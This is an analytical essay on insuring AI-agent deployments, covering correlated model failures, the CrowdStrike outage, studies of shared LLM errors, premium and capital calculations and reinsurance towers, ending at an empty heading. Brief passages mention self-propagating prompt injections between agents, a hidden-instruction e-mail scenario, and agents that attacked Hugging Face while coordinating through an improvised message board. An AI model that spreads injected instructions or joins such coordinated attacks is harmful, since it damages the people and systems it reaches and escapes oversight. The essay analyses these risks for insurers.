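Universal vulnerabilities affect agents from different suppliers. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injections (instructions hidden in content that an agent reads) that make an agent pass the same instructions on to other agents. Trout and colleagues think rapid change offers some protection, because developers rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to build up losses than a toxic material had, for example. This is a fair point about old flaws, but frequent replacement also gives providers more chances to send a new flaw to all their customers at once.

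Interaction between agents is the hardest source to assess because it requires no shared component. Trout and colleagues compare it to trading algorithms that cause a market crash by reacting to each other's sales. They expect that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time. No catastrophe of this kind has happened so far, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated through an improvised message board.

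### A failed model compared with a hurricane

Insurers cover hurricanes, which also hit many policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues argue that a failed model is harder to insure for two reasons. First, the failure arises inside a supplier that every affected firm has chosen, whereas a hurricane comes from outside the system and has a name and a date. Second, hurricane damage rises with wind speed, which anyone can measure, but there is no agreed scale for how badly a model has failed.

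The lack of a severity scale seems the more serious problem. For policyholders, a defective update is also an external event, and an insurer can easily name a provider in a contract. But the insurer can't say in advance how much worse one defect will be than another, since the provider's status page may label both a model that invents product descriptions and one that approves false invoices as "degraded".

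Leung and colleagues regard independence and an affordable premium as the binding conditions among the six for insurability. The illustrative portfolio makes it less clear that affordability is binding, because the shock adds only $1,500 a year to each firm's expected loss. Affordability again depends on the cost of the extra capital, here $144m. None of the 26 insurance items in their study covered an insurer against claims accumulating across its policyholders.

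Leung and colleagues also say the correlation problem would be smaller than it seems if a serious failure at a model provider caused widespread losses and the insurance market carried on much as before. No model provider has yet had such a failure, but a security company has.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company whose software protects other firms' computers, released a faulty update that caused Windows machines to fail around the world. Airlines grounded planes and businesses closed, although no attacker was involved. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct loss to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4bn. As the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* explains, this covers only those companies' lost revenue and extra expenses, so it is not a worldwide total.

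The CrowdStrike outage affected 125 of the 500 companies. Fortune (2024) reports that nearly 60 per cent of the 500 were CrowdStrike customers. If all the affected companies were customers, the update hurt roughly four customers in ten, which is close to the one-in-two chance in the illustrative shock. Healthcare and banking together bore 57 per cent of the losses but had only 20 per cent of the revenue, and the average loss ranged from $6m for a manufacturer to $143m for an airline.

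Several organisations estimated the insured part within weeks.

| Estimate | Insured loss |
|---|---|
| Property Claim Services, a unit of Verisk | At least $250m |
| Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker | $300m to $1bn |
| CyberCube, a risk-analytics company | $400m to $1.5bn |
| Parametrix, for the 500 companies only | $540m to $1.08bn |

The first figure comes from Carrier Management (2024) and the second from Fortune. The ranges are wide and hard to reconcile, since Parametrix's minimum for 500 companies is higher than Guy Carpenter's minimum for the whole market. But in all of them, the insured loss is a small fraction of the damage. Parametrix estimated 10 to 20 per cent for the companies in its study, because large firms bear a large first part of each loss themselves and their policy limits were low compared with what an outage can cost. According to Fortune, policies would also pay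 less because the outage was short and was not caused by an attack.

CyberCube estimated that the CrowdStrike outage cost insurers 3 to 10 per cent of the $15bn that firms worldwide then paid for cyber insurance each year, and expected the market to see a loss of that size every two to six years. In its models of much rarer events, with a one in 200 chance per year, losses could reach 234 per cent of premiums, or about $35bn on premiums of $15bn. In Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*, people in the industry said the financial effects had been negligible, but also called the event a "close call".

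The outage therefore gives some support to the view that insurers can withstand common shocks, although they did well largely because their customers bore most of the loss. Buyers want policies for agent failures with low deductibles and high limits, which would remove that protection. A common defect in AI agents could also last longer than the outage, because a subtle defect is harder to notice than a crashed computer, and an agent might go on approving payments for weeks. Parametrix warned insurers not to rely on this one event when they model future failures.

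Another shared supplier failed in 2025, when a ransomware attack on the airport software MUSE disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. An analyst at CyberCube told S&P Global (2025) that insurers watch closely for this pattern, in which one supplier's outage causes many small and medium-sized claims across dozens of insurers.

### Spreading the firms over several models

The obvious remedy is to limit how many policyholders depend on one provider. Suppose the 600 firms are spread evenly over three providers, each with its own 1 per cent yearly chance of a defect. A defect at one provider would then hit 100 firms on average and cost $50m.

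The expected loss is still $11.5m, because there are three possible shocks, each a third as large. At least one provider now fails in almost 3 per cent of years, up from 1 per cent. But two fail in the same year only about once in 3,400 years, so the once-in-200-years loss falls from $160m to about $64m.

All of that benefit depends on the providers failing independently. If the three models share a flaw that defeats all of them in the same 1 per cent of years, the once-in-200-years loss goes back to $160m. An insurer that looked only at value at risk would again miss the danger from a rarer shared flaw. Suppose the providers fail independently as before, but each year there is also a one in 400 chance that something defeats all three together. The once-in-200-years loss rises only slightly, to about $66m, but expected shortfall in the worst 0.5 per cent of years rises from $69m to about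 $116m.

### Whether different models fail together

Engineers met this problem long before AI agents. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, on the assumption that the teams will make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in 1986. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes how 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a missile-launch decision program from the same specification, without communicating. On a million random test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

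Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry test. Independent failures would have produced about 115 cases in which two or more programs failed on the same input, but the researchers counted 429. The most common mistake was to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size by calculating the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs made this mistake, including programs by agents from different companies and in all three languages.

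Voting still cut the average number of failures on the million inputs from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. More than two thirds of all possible groups never failed, but the rest averaged 416 failures, close to the maximum of 419 for any group. This suggests that voting removed the individual mistakes but left the shared one almost unchanged. An insurer that spreads its customers over several models should expect a similar result, with fewer medium-sized shocks but little change in the largest.

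A broader test, in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), gave a similar result. It used twelve models to solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, which was only 44 per cent of the improvement possible if failures had been independent. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible improvement. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt, so using different suppliers does add some diversity.

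Models also tend to make the same mistakes outside of code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 per cent. In a second set of 349 models, with more options per question, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice. The comparison with random choice slightly overstates the effect, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and unrelated people would also tend to pick them.

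The most important result for an insurer is that more accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies and designs. If this continues, better models will mean fewer ordinary claims, but the remaining failures will be more likely to be shared across models. Kim and colleagues also found that a model marking another model's answers accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake. A firm that has a second provider's model supervise its agent therefore gets less protection than it might think.

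Older models showed the same pattern. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 tested models got wrong.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even if the models don't share flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. On this measure, two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no particular flaw. Some answers may also have been in the models' training data. The study is therefore weaker evidence of shared flaws than the coding experiments, which compare actual failures with what would be expected if the models failed independently.

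#### From shared errors to simultaneous claims

None of these studies measured insurance losses, and models that make the same mistakes do not necessarily cause claims in the same year. If every model mishandles one rare kind of invoice, each firm suffers a loss only when such an invoice arrives. The claims would be spread over time, and the insurer would see a higher ordinary failure rate instead of many claims at once. Errors shared across providers lead to simultaneous claims only if something exposes many firms to the dangerous input at the same time, such as an attacker's mass e-mail, a change in a widely used data source or a sudden market movement.

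Insurers also can't infer that risks are independent just because the vendors have different names. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because providers train on overlapping public data, may build on common base models, and evaluate their products on the same tests. It recommends measuring the correlation directly and repeating the measurement after every model update. This is sound advice, but most insurers would need outside help to follow it.

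### Correlations too small to notice

In the first example, where 600 firms use one model, the average correlation between two firms' yearly losses is only about 0.04. A statistician looking at any two of the firms would probably call them unrelated. Carolyn Kousky and Roger Cooke, who have studied disaster insurance, call such small dependencies micro-correlations and warn that they add up when an insurer combines many policies.

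For N policies with the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the standard deviation of the total is

σ × √(N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)).

With 1,000 policies, a standard deviation of $70,000 per policy and no correlation between losses, the standard deviation of the total loss is $2.2m. A correlation of 0.01 between each pair of policies raises it to $7.3m. The variance of the total is the sum of 1,000 individual variances and almost a million covariances, so even very small covariances can make up most of it.

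The same effect undermines diversification between insurers. If two insurers each hold N of these policies, the correlation between their total losses is

Nρ ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

When ρ is 0.01 and each insurer has 1,000 policies, the correlation between the two insurers' losses is 0.91. Swapping half their customers would make them hardly any safer, and a reinsurer that covered both would nearly always face their bad years together.

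Claims data are unlikely to reveal a correlation between policyholders' losses soon enough for an insurer to act on it. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.01 from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 independent pairs of observations. An insurer may have thousands of policies, but a shock that hits them all in the same year counts as only one observation. The insurer therefore has to look for the common cause directly, by examining what its customers share.

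### When a larger pool is riskier

Pooling can also fail when losses are completely independent, if they are heavy-tailed enough. With very heavy tails, a pool's total is usually large because one loss is enormous, so the chance that n losses together exceed a high amount x is roughly n times the chance that a single one does. For Pareto losses with minimum θ and tail exponent α, the chance is n(θ ÷ x)^α. Setting this to 0.5 per cent and dividing x by n gives the once-in-200-years loss per policy:

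θ × 200^(1/α) × n^(1/α − 1).

A larger pool needs less money per policy if α is above 1, because the exponent of n is then negative, and more if α is below 1. If each policy produces one loss a year, pooling 100 policies raises the amount needed per policy by about two thirds when α is 0.9. It multiplies the amount by about five when α is 0.74, the value Henderson and colleagues estimated for the number of victims in cyber events.

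Rustam Ibragimov, Dwight Jaffee and Johan Walden analysed what heavy-tailed risks mean for disaster insurance in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets* (2009). Real losses have an upper bound, so a large enough pool eventually diversifies the risk. But a small pool of very heavy-tailed risks can be worse than no pool, and an insurer may have to pass through that stage before reaching a safe size. Each insurer can then reasonably refuse to join, even though everyone would benefit if they all joined.

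The illustrative insurer avoids this problem because each policy pays at most $500,000. Anyone who covers losses far above such limits would face the problem, including a group of AI developers that agreed to pay each other's largest liabilities.

### What to map and which scenarios to run

According to Trout and colleagues, nobody yet systematically tracks how many agents depend on the same models, cloud hosts, tools and data sources. An insurer can start by listing which of its own customers depend on each one. PocketOS, for instance, would appear on three lists, under Cursor for its coding agent, Anthropic for the model and Railway for hosting. If the insurer asked only for the name of the agent on its application form, it would miss the other two.

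The form should also ask what backups the firm has and whether it has tested them. A backup can become unavailable when many firms need it at once, or it may run on the same cloud host as the main model. Parametrix also advises insurers to diversify by industry and company size, since CrowdStrike's update hit airlines much harder than manufacturers.

Trout and colleagues would also map the connections between firms' agents, including how much traffic passes through each. Only this part of the map addresses losses from interacting agents. A single insurer probably couldn't build it, because most of the agents belong to companies it doesn't insure.

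An insurer can use the map to see which firms a failure could reach, and a scenario to estimate what it would cost. Trout and colleagues want each scenario to include a defined event, how it spreads, a probable maximum loss, a loss estimate for a 1-in-100 or 1-in-250 year, and the capital it would use up. Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies have published scenarios of this kind for cyber risk. The simple set below uses invented figures for the illustrative portfolio.

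| Scenario | Firms exposed | Share that claim | Average payment | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider goes offline for a day | 600 | 80% | $25,000 | $12m |
| Provider releases a defective model | 600 | 50% | $500,000 | $150m |
| Hidden instruction spreads through a shared e-mail tool | 800 | 25% | $400,000 | $80m |
| Cloud host fails for two days | 450 | 60% | $100,000 | $27m |
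| Court ruling widens deployers' liability | 1,000 | 5% | $500,000 | $25m |

The e-mail scenario affects more firms than the defective model does, because it can hit a firm whichever model it uses. Spreading customers over three providers would cut the loss from the defective model to about $50m but leave the e-mail loss at $80m. The insurer would also need to check whether scenarios can combine. If the model provider rents its computers from the same cloud host, a two-day failure there would also take the model offline, and firms that use the model but have no contract with the host would claim too.

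These figures are guesses until somebody tests them, and the share of exposed firms that claim is usually the weakest. The insurer can still use them to set a ceiling on its exposure to each supplier. The largest number of customers it can accept on one model is

tolerated loss ÷ (share that claim × average payment).

If the illustrative insurer can afford to lose $60m to one defective model, it should accept no more than 240 firms that depend on that model, instead of the 600 it has. If the defect might affect every user and not just half, the ceiling is 120. The e-mail scenario needs a separate ceiling on customers that use the same e-mail tool, because they may depend on different models. With the same $60m tolerance, that ceiling is 600 firms, instead of the current 800. The insurer could also lower its policy limits for that kind of event or require customers to block such messages.

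## Setting the premium and the capital behind it

If the illustrative insurer keeps all 600 firms that use one model, it needs enough capital to pay for a defect in that model, and its customers have to cover the yearly cost of that capital. The basic premium formula is

premium = expected loss + expenses + r × capital.

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, as a percentage on top of what the money earns in safe assets. A simple rule is to hold capital equal to the 1-in-200-year loss minus the expected loss, since premiums already cover the expected loss. The examples below follow this rule, leave out expenses and set r at 10 per cent.

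If failures are independent, the insurer needs $16m − $10m = $6m of capital, which costs $0.6m a year. The total premium is $10.6m, or $10,600 per policy.

The common shock, which has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, raises the expected loss to $11.5m and the once-in-200-years loss to $160m. Capital is now $148.5m and costs $14.85m a year, so the premium is $26,350 per policy. The expected loss is 15 per cent higher than before, but the premium is two and a half times as high, and more than half of it pays for capital. The premium therefore depends heavily on r. An insurer that could raise the same capital at 5 per cent instead of 10 would charge about $18,900.

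### What each firm adds to the capital

A single price of $26,350 hides a large difference between customers. Dietz and Walker (2016), in *Ambiguity and insurance*, start from a model in which an insurer prices each new contract by the capital it adds to the existing portfolio:

price = expected loss and administrative costs + r × (capital with the contract − capital without it).

A firm that runs its agent on the shared model has an expected loss of $12,500, because the shock adds $2,500 to the usual $10,000. In a shock year, the firm also adds about $250,000 to the insurer's loss, so the insurer needs another $247,500 of capital, which costs $24,750 to hold. The firm's premium is therefore $37,250. A firm on a different model has an expected loss of $10,000 and requires almost no extra capital, because the money held for the shock would also cover a bad year of ordinary failures. Its premium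 is about $10,000.

If the insurer charges everyone $26,350, the 400 firms on other models overpay by more than $16,000 each and have good reason to leave. If they left, the insurer would have to charge the remaining 600 firms $37,250 each and would still need the same $148.5m of capital.

### When nobody knows the chance of the shock

No claims record supports the 1 per cent figure. The next table shows different values for it and compares two capital rules, one based on value at risk and the other on expected shortfall, both for the worst 0.5 per cent of years.

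| Yearly chance of the shock | Expected loss per policy | Premium, capital set by value at risk | Premium, capital set by expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,600 | $10,700 |
| 0.2% | $10,300 | $10,900 | $16,700 |
| 0.4% | $10,600 | $11,300 | $22,700 |
| 0.6% | $10,900 | $25,200 | $26,000 |
| 1% | $11,500 | $26,350 | $26,900 |
| 5% | $17,500 | $32,600 | $32,900 |

Under value at risk, the premium more than doubles as the probability of the shock rises from 0.4 to 0.6 per cent, a difference far too small for any insurer to detect. At 0.2 per cent, the shock is rarer than the 1-in-200 threshold, so value at risk excludes it and is only $16.5m. The insurer could meet a 1-in-200 capital rule and still owe almost ten times what it has if the shock occurs.

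Expected shortfall at 0.2 per cent is about $74m. Two fifths of the worst years are shock years costing about $160m each, and the rest are bad ordinary years costing about $17m each. The premium rises steadily as the shock becomes more likely, which makes expected shortfall the better basis for a price. It requires estimating the size of losses beyond the threshold, but the policy limits and the number of firms on each model make that easier to estimate than the shock's probability.

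An insurer can charge for a loss and still be unable to pay it, however. An insurer with $74m would fail in a $160m shock, and its customers would receive less than half of what it owed them. To survive, it would have to hold the full $160m and charge about $25,300 per policy, even though the chance of the shock is only 0.2 per cent. An insurer should therefore set its minimum capital by working through the shock as a scenario, whatever statistical measure it uses for pricing.

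### How insurers charge for ambiguity

Ambiguity is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. A fair coin toss is risky but unambiguous, whereas a defect in next year's model is risky and ambiguous. Insurers commonly respond to ambiguity by adding a loading, which is an amount charged on top of the expected loss.

Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, measured these loadings by asking insurance professionals to price invented risks. In one case, an underground tank of toxic chemicals had a 1 per cent chance of a leak costing $1m, so the expected loss was $10,000. The researchers told the underwriters to leave out expenses and profit, and varied how much knowledge experts were said to have.

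| | Known size of loss | Uncertain size of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the probability | $17,500 | $24,400 |
| Experts disagree on the probability | $27,000 | $32,300 |

The best estimates of the probability and size of the loss were the same in all four cases. Even when both were known, the underwriters charged 75 per cent more than the expected loss, possibly because they were considering their company's whole portfolio rather than this one risk.

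A survey of actuaries is closer to the problem of a shared model. The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computer parts, each with a 1 per cent chance of needing a $100 repair. Ambiguity about that chance raised the median price for $100 of cover from $1.05 to $2 when the parts failed independently, and from about $1.20 to $11 when they would all fail together.

Ordinary caution could explain some of the increase for independent failures, because an insurer that doesn't know the failure rate may have underpriced all 100,000 parts at once. That explanation doesn't work when all the parts fail together, because the insurer then faces a single all-or-nothing loss, and its best estimate of the probability is still 1 per cent. The ninefold increase therefore looks like aversion to ambiguity itself.

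Ambiguity can also make insurers refuse a risk. In interviews, reinsurers said they would probably cover an unfamiliar risk, or one on which experts disagreed, though perhaps at a higher price. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected that important information was missing or couldn't judge the quality of the information they had. An applicant with no record of what its agent has done would probably raise the same concerns.

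These surveys are more than 30 years old and used hypothetical contracts. Only 14 to 22 actuaries priced each version of the warranty, and 9 per cent of the reinsurers replied. The exact loadings are therefore a poor guide to today's market, but all three professions showed the same pattern.

#### Whether the loading is justified

An insurer can load a premium for ambiguity twice by accident. Kunreuther and colleagues describe an actuary who multiplied an expected loss by a "confidence factor" of 1.25. An underwriter who does not know that the resulting figure already includes an allowance for ambiguity may add another. Two loadings of 25 per cent raise the price by 56 per cent. The researchers suggest that actuaries and underwriters disclose their adjustments to each other, which would cost very little.

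But a price well above what the official estimate implies may also be right. Trout and colleagues describe how insurers put the frequency of serious nuclear accidents at about one per 400 reactor-years, when a government report put it at one per 20,000. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude, so most of the fiftyfold difference came from a better estimate of the risk rather than from a loading.

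### Pricing over several models

Dietz and Walker replace rules of thumb with a formula for capital. Instead of choosing one model of the risk, the insurer takes the highest and lowest probabilities of ruin that its plausible models give for a certain amount of capital. It then holds the smallest amount for which

w × highest probability + (1 − w) × lowest probability ≤ 0.5 per cent.

The weight w expresses the insurer's attitude to ambiguity. At w = 1 the insurer considers only the most pessimistic model, and at w = 0 only the most optimistic. When the models are spread symmetrically, 0.5 is neutral. The expected loss in the premium still comes from the insurer's best estimate, so the formula keeps the insurer's beliefs separate from its caution.

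Suppose two teams of modellers put the yearly chance of the shock at 0.1 per cent and 0.7 per cent, and the insurer finds them equally credible. The average is 0.4 per cent, and the expected loss is $10,600 per policy. A neutral insurer sets its capital using the average, so it holds none for the shock and charges $11,300. An insurer that uses only the pessimistic model charges about $25,200. The difference of $13,900 is a loading for ambiguity. An insurer starts to hold capital for the shock when it gives the pessimistic model a weight of two thirds, so a small change in attitude can decide whether it could pay for the shock. This jump again comes from the value-at-risk threshold. With capital set by expected shortfall, even the neutral insurer would charge $22,700.

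Ambiguity about ordinary failures costs much less. If the models agree on how widely losses scatter but disagree on the average, Dietz and Walker find that ambiguity adds capital of

(2w − 1) × half the range of the averages.

If the failure rate could be from 1 to 3 per cent, the illustrative portfolio's expected loss without the shock is between $5m and $15m. The most cautious insurer adds $5m of capital, which costs $500 per policy. Better information about the shock could change the premium by thousands of dollars, so an insurer with a limited research budget should study the shared model first.

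Many insurers average their models, which is called blending. *Pricing ambiguity in catastrophe risk insurance* applied the weighted rule to hurricane models for Florida and Dominica, and found that blending can make an insurer set prices as if it liked ambiguity. The same could happen with agents. If three models put the chance of the shock at 0.1 per cent and a fourth puts it at 0.7 per cent, the average is 0.25 per cent. The insurer then holds the same capital as one that uses the weighted rule and gives the pessimistic model a weight of only a quarter. If the three optimistic models share the same assumptions, they shouldn't count as three separate estimates.

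### Rating factors and market prices

The pricing formula that Trout and colleagues propose for agents looks quite different:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system factor × sector factor × accumulation factor) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

The first three terms give the expected loss, and the factors adjust it for the agent, the industry and the chance that many customers claim together. The formula has no separate term for capital, so the accumulation factor and the profit margin must cover its cost. With no profit margin, the illustrative insurer would need an accumulation factor of about 3.7 for firms on the shared model and about 1 for the others. If it used the average of 2.6 for everyone, it would again be charging the flat price that drives good customers away.

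For the **system factor**, Trout and colleagues would examine whether the agent deals with customers, whether it recommends actions or carries them out, how open-ended its work is and whether it works with other agents. Zhu's scale runs from chatbots to assistants that need approval, agents that act alone, groups of agents and finally agents that control machinery. He expects more autonomy to affect the frequency and size of claims. The scale is a sensible starting point, but no claims data yet show how much the price should rise at each step.

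The **sector factor** reflects that the same mistake costs more in some industries than in others. An agent's error at a financial firm can lead to regulatory action and market losses, while the same error in a shop's ordering system may only leave it with excess stock.

If insurers priced by usage, much as some car insurers do with recorded driving data, light users would no longer subsidise heavy ones. Trout and colleagues expect this to make insurance affordable for some small deployments.

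#### Discounts for safeguards

Cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, and nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineering reports. Trout and colleagues want premiums for agents to vary in a similar way, with larger discounts for stronger protection. For example, a defence against prompt injection that separates instructions from untrusted data by design would earn a larger discount than one that only tries to recognise attacks and can miss new ones.

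A percentage discount on the whole premium can be too large for a safeguard that reduces only ordinary failures. Suppose a firm on the shared model adds an approval step that halves its ordinary failures but doesn't protect against a defect in the model. The step saves the insurer $5,000 a year in expected losses, but a 25 per cent discount on the firm's $37,250 premium would take off about $9,300. The insurer should discount only the part of the premium that the safeguard affects. A tested backup model from another provider might justify a much larger discount than the approval step, because it could reduce the capital the insurer holds against a defect in the shared model.

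#### Low limits and exclusions

Insurers respond to ambiguity partly by limiting what they cover. Trout and colleagues describe standalone AI policies as expensive, scarce and often narrow, with limits one or two orders of magnitude below what the largest deployments will need. They think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, and recommend excluding losses caused by failures of a provider's model.

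An exclusion of this kind would return the illustrative premium to $10,600. The firms would then bear the shock themselves, at an average cost of $1,500 a year each and a total of $150m when it happens. The insurer would also have to prove where each loss began, because a mistake in the firm's own settings can look exactly like a fault in the model. Without detailed logs, this could lead to expensive disputes.

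It is hard to judge whether a premium is expensive without knowing the expected loss. Buyers can compare quotes by dividing the premium by the limit. For the illustrative policies, this ratio is 2.1 per cent with independent failures, 5.3 per cent for the average firm with the shock and 7.5 per cent for a firm on the shared model. A quote of 5 per cent would be far too high for one firm and too low for another with an identical agent, because the price depends on which other firms the insurer covers.

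### When no price suits both sides

Xu and colleagues give a test for whether insured automation is worthwhile, which compares its total cost with the money the agent saves or earns for the buyer. The total includes the expected claim, a loading for the tail, any human review and administration. If it exceeds the value to the buyer, no price is acceptable to both the insurer and the buyer.

Suppose a firm on the shared model gains $20,000 a year from its agent before any failures. Its expected loss is $12,500, so the agent is profitable on average. But the insurer needs a premium of $37,250, almost twice the gain. The firm can give up the agent, run it uninsured with a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of losing $500,000, or move to a different model. Insurance on a different model would cost about $10,000, leaving the firm half the gain.

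A buyer may refuse a price even when automation would still be profitable after paying it, because the buyer can choose to go uninsured. If the same firm gained $60,000 a year from automation, it could afford the $37,250 premium. But a large company can absorb a $500,000 loss and has little reason to pay three times the expected loss to avoid it. A very small firm with only $50,000 to lose may also refuse, because bankruptcy already protects it from the rest of the loss.

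Insurers may also be more averse to ambiguity than their customers are. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989) asked actuaries and other economically trained people to price cover both as firms selling it and as consumers buying it. When losses were unlikely, participants were averse to ambiguity in both roles, but more so as sellers. Disagreement about the chance of a model failure could therefore raise the insurer's minimum price more than it raises the price customers will pay.

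Xu and colleagues simulated a market in which the premium for each task was its expected loss plus a tail loading, equal to λ times the task's own expected shortfall. They counted an insurer as solvent if one period's premiums covered its claims and administrative costs, without outside capital or reinsurance. With λ at 1, the loading raised the solvency rate from 4.5 to 79.8 per cent, but fewer customers bought cover. With λ at 0.3, the rate rose only from 1.7 to 23.8 per cent. More detailed information about each task could not replace the loading.

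The trade-off is probably less severe for a real insurer, because this formula prices each risk's tail as if the insurer covered nothing else. An illustrative firm with no exposure to the shock has an expected shortfall of $200,000 in its worst 5 per cent of years. Even a λ of 0.3 would add $60,000 to that firm's premium, on top of an expected loss of $10,000, although the pool needs only $600 per firm for capital. A tail loading should depend on how much the firm adds to the tail of the whole portfolio, as in the model Dietz and Walker use.

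Human review can sometimes prevent enough losses to make the premium affordable. With λ at 1, choosing the best control for each task raised the share of viable tasks in the simulated data from 51.5 to 67.5 per cent. On real coding logs, it raised the share only from 83.6 to 83.9 per cent, so the benefit depends heavily on the kind of work.

### Signs that the price is too low

A sound price that allows for a common shock looks excessive for years before the shock occurs. If the illustrative insurer charges $26,350, claims take only 38 per cent of its premiums in an ordinary year. A competitor charging $15,000 would pay out 67 per cent and still appear to be doing well. But averaged over all years, it would earn only 2.4 per cent on the $148.5m of capital it should be holding. It could report a better return by holding less capital, and its claims would not reveal the problem before the shock.

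Competition on price is therefore a warning sign, especially if insurers also ask applicants fewer questions. Trout and colleagues argue that such competition delayed basic security requirements in cyber insurance, and that stricter requirements could have softened the ransomware surge behind the abrupt rise in premiums in 2020 and 2021. Among large cyber insurers, the gap in claims relative to premiums between the 25% with the lowest ratios and the 25% with the highest grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020. Trout and colleagues attribute part of this gap to better selection and control of risks, so it would be dangerous to copy a competitor's price without also copying its checks.

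Underwriters may also be too optimistic about their customers. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey believed their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different groups and used different standards, but the gap is wide enough that it should worry anyone who sets premiums based on questionnaires.

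*Rapid growth without claims data* can hide the fact that a premium is too low, because premiums arrive before many of the claims. Suppose an insurer charges $10,600 per policy when the true expected loss is $12,500, and half of each year's claims arrive a year late. While the insurer doubles its number of policies every year, the claims it receives equal only 88 per cent of premiums. Once growth stops, they rise to 118 per cent, so the insurer discovers the loss only after it has sold many underpriced policies.

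Insurers are supposed to avoid this mistake by setting aside reserves for claims that have not yet arrived. They normally estimate those claims from the pattern of earlier years, which a new line of business doesn't have. If reserves repeatedly prove too small, the original premiums were probably too low as well. Liability claims over agents could take especially long to arrive if customers notice a subtle error late or courts take years to decide who must pay.

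By then the insurer may have to correct several years of prices at once. Kunreuther and colleagues describe how, in the mid-1980s, American insurers raised prices sharply, reduced cover and left many customers without any. They cite research suggesting that insurers ration cover most where future and unsettled claims are hardest to estimate. Firms that had built agents into their operations because insurance was cheap could lose their cover just after the first large loss.

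## Passing the largest losses to reinsurers, investors and the state

The illustrative insurer pays about $10m in an ordinary year and about $160m in a year when the shared model fails, but it doesn't have to keep all of that risk. Insurers arrange cover in a tower, a stack of layers in which each party pays only after the layer below has paid in full. Parties near the top rarely pay but may owe a great deal when they do.

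| Level | Who supplies the money | What triggers payment | What it costs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's own retention | The deployer | Any covered loss | No premium, but the firm needs spare cash | The firm runs out of money |
| Insurer | Its policyholders and shareholders | A loss that fits the policy wording | Expected loss, expenses and a return on capital | One cause hits too many policies |
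| Reinsurer | Its clients and shareholders | The insurer's losses pass an agreed amount | The same items, often with less capital | Other insurers claim for the same event, or the reinsurer refuses to renew |
| Industry mutual | Member companies, partly after the loss | A member's liability exceeds its own insurance | Yearly contributions and the risk of a further bill | One event weakens all the members |
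| Catastrophe bond | Investors, in advance | An event or amount fixed in the bond's terms | Interest of several times the expected loss | The terms don't match the loss |
| Government | Taxpayers | An event that a law or an official recognises | Whatever the law sets, sometimes nothing | Disputes over the trigger, or carelessness lower down |

Few towers have all six levels, and their order can vary. Raising the bottom level does little to reduce the insurer's loss from a common shock. If each firm in the illustration paid the first $50,000 of its own loss, a defective model would still cost the insurer about $135m. A tower can also be too short to cover the loss. If the defect hit all 600 firms on the model instead of half, the insurer would owe just over $300m, and with a tower that ended at $160m it would have to pay the rest itself.

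### Keeping a layer or selling it

The illustrative layer covers $100m of a year's losses above the first $60m. Independent failures would almost never reach $60m, so the layer pays only when the shared model fails, about once in 100 years. It then pays nearly the full $100m, so its expected loss is about $1m a year.

The insurer needs about $99m of capital to keep this layer. At 10 per cent, that capital costs $9.9m a year, and the expected loss brings the total to about $11m. Selling the layer saves money if someone else will cover it for less than eleven times the expected loss.

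A reinsurer may be able to charge less for the layer, because it also covers hurricanes, earthquakes and aircraft, which seldom cause their worst losses in the same year. If it needed only $30m of extra capital to take on the layer, it could charge about $4m. But if it had already sold similar layers to other insurers whose customers use the same model, all the layers would pay out together. Each new layer would then need nearly its full $99m of capital, and the price would return to about $11m.

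Reinsurance contracts usually last a year, so a reinsurer can raise its price or withdraw after a disaster. Moneycab's *Markt für Katastrophenanleihen steuert laut Studie auf erneutes Rekordjahr zu*, citing the reinsurer Scor, reports that risk-adjusted reinsurance prices in the United States fell by 15 to 20 per cent from a year earlier at the June and July 2026 renewals. Those prices mostly reflect familiar risks such as hurricanes, so they are a poor guide to what a reinsurer would charge to cover losses from AI agents.

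#### The catastrophe bond

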